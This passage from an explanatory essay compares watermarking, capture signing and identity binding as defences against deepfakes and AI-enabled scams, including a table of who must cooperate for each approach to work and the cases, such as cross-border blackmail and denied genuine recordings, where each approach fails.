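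Taiwan's checks pushed some scam advertisements into other countries, and platforms abroad may ignore a country's rules altogether. A government can fine a company that has local staff and customers, but it has much less influence over a small site that has neither.

### Whose cooperation does each approach need?

A forger can use any generator, so marking works against him only if every generator good enough for his purpose adds a durable mark. He has less choice about where the clip appears, because to influence voters who use Facebook, he has to post it there or persuade somebody else to.

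| Approach | Who has to cooperate | What happens if one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Marks added by the operator | Every company with a suitable generator, and the platforms that read the marks | The forger uses the generator that adds no mark |
| Watermarks trained into weights | The developer, and anyone who later changes the model | An altered copy can spread without the mark |
| Signing at capture | Camera makers, photographers, editing programs and platforms | A genuine picture loses its proof, but a fake doesn't gain any |
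| Identity binding | The platform, whoever checks identities, and the courts or police | The abuser can move to another platform but may lose his audience |

This makes identity binding better suited to public posts and advertisements when open-weight models are widespread. A single large platform can get some benefit from introducing it even if other platforms don't adopt it. The benefit is greatest where the audience is hard to replace, as with advertisements on a very large social network. It is smaller when someone uses a rented account, or when an honest user shares a fake she believes is real.

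Marking can still help with the many files that people make on large hosted services and never try to disguise. If most people keep using a few big companies' apps because these are better or more convenient, marks could remain common even though anyone can download another generator.

Neither approach does much about a blackmailer abroad who makes a fake nude with an altered open-weight model and sends it to his victim from a throwaway account. He doesn't need a public audience, and the picture can frighten her even if she knows how he made it. The two approaches also do little about cloned-voice calls from countries that won't help the police.

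Both approaches also fail when someone denies a genuine recording that has no signature. If the mayor really confessed in the restaurant and a customer filmed it on an old phone, the video would have no AI mark, but neither would a fake from an open-weight model. Even if the customer posted it under his verified legal name and swore that he was there, the mayor could call it a deepfake, and the editor would have to find other people who heard the confession.
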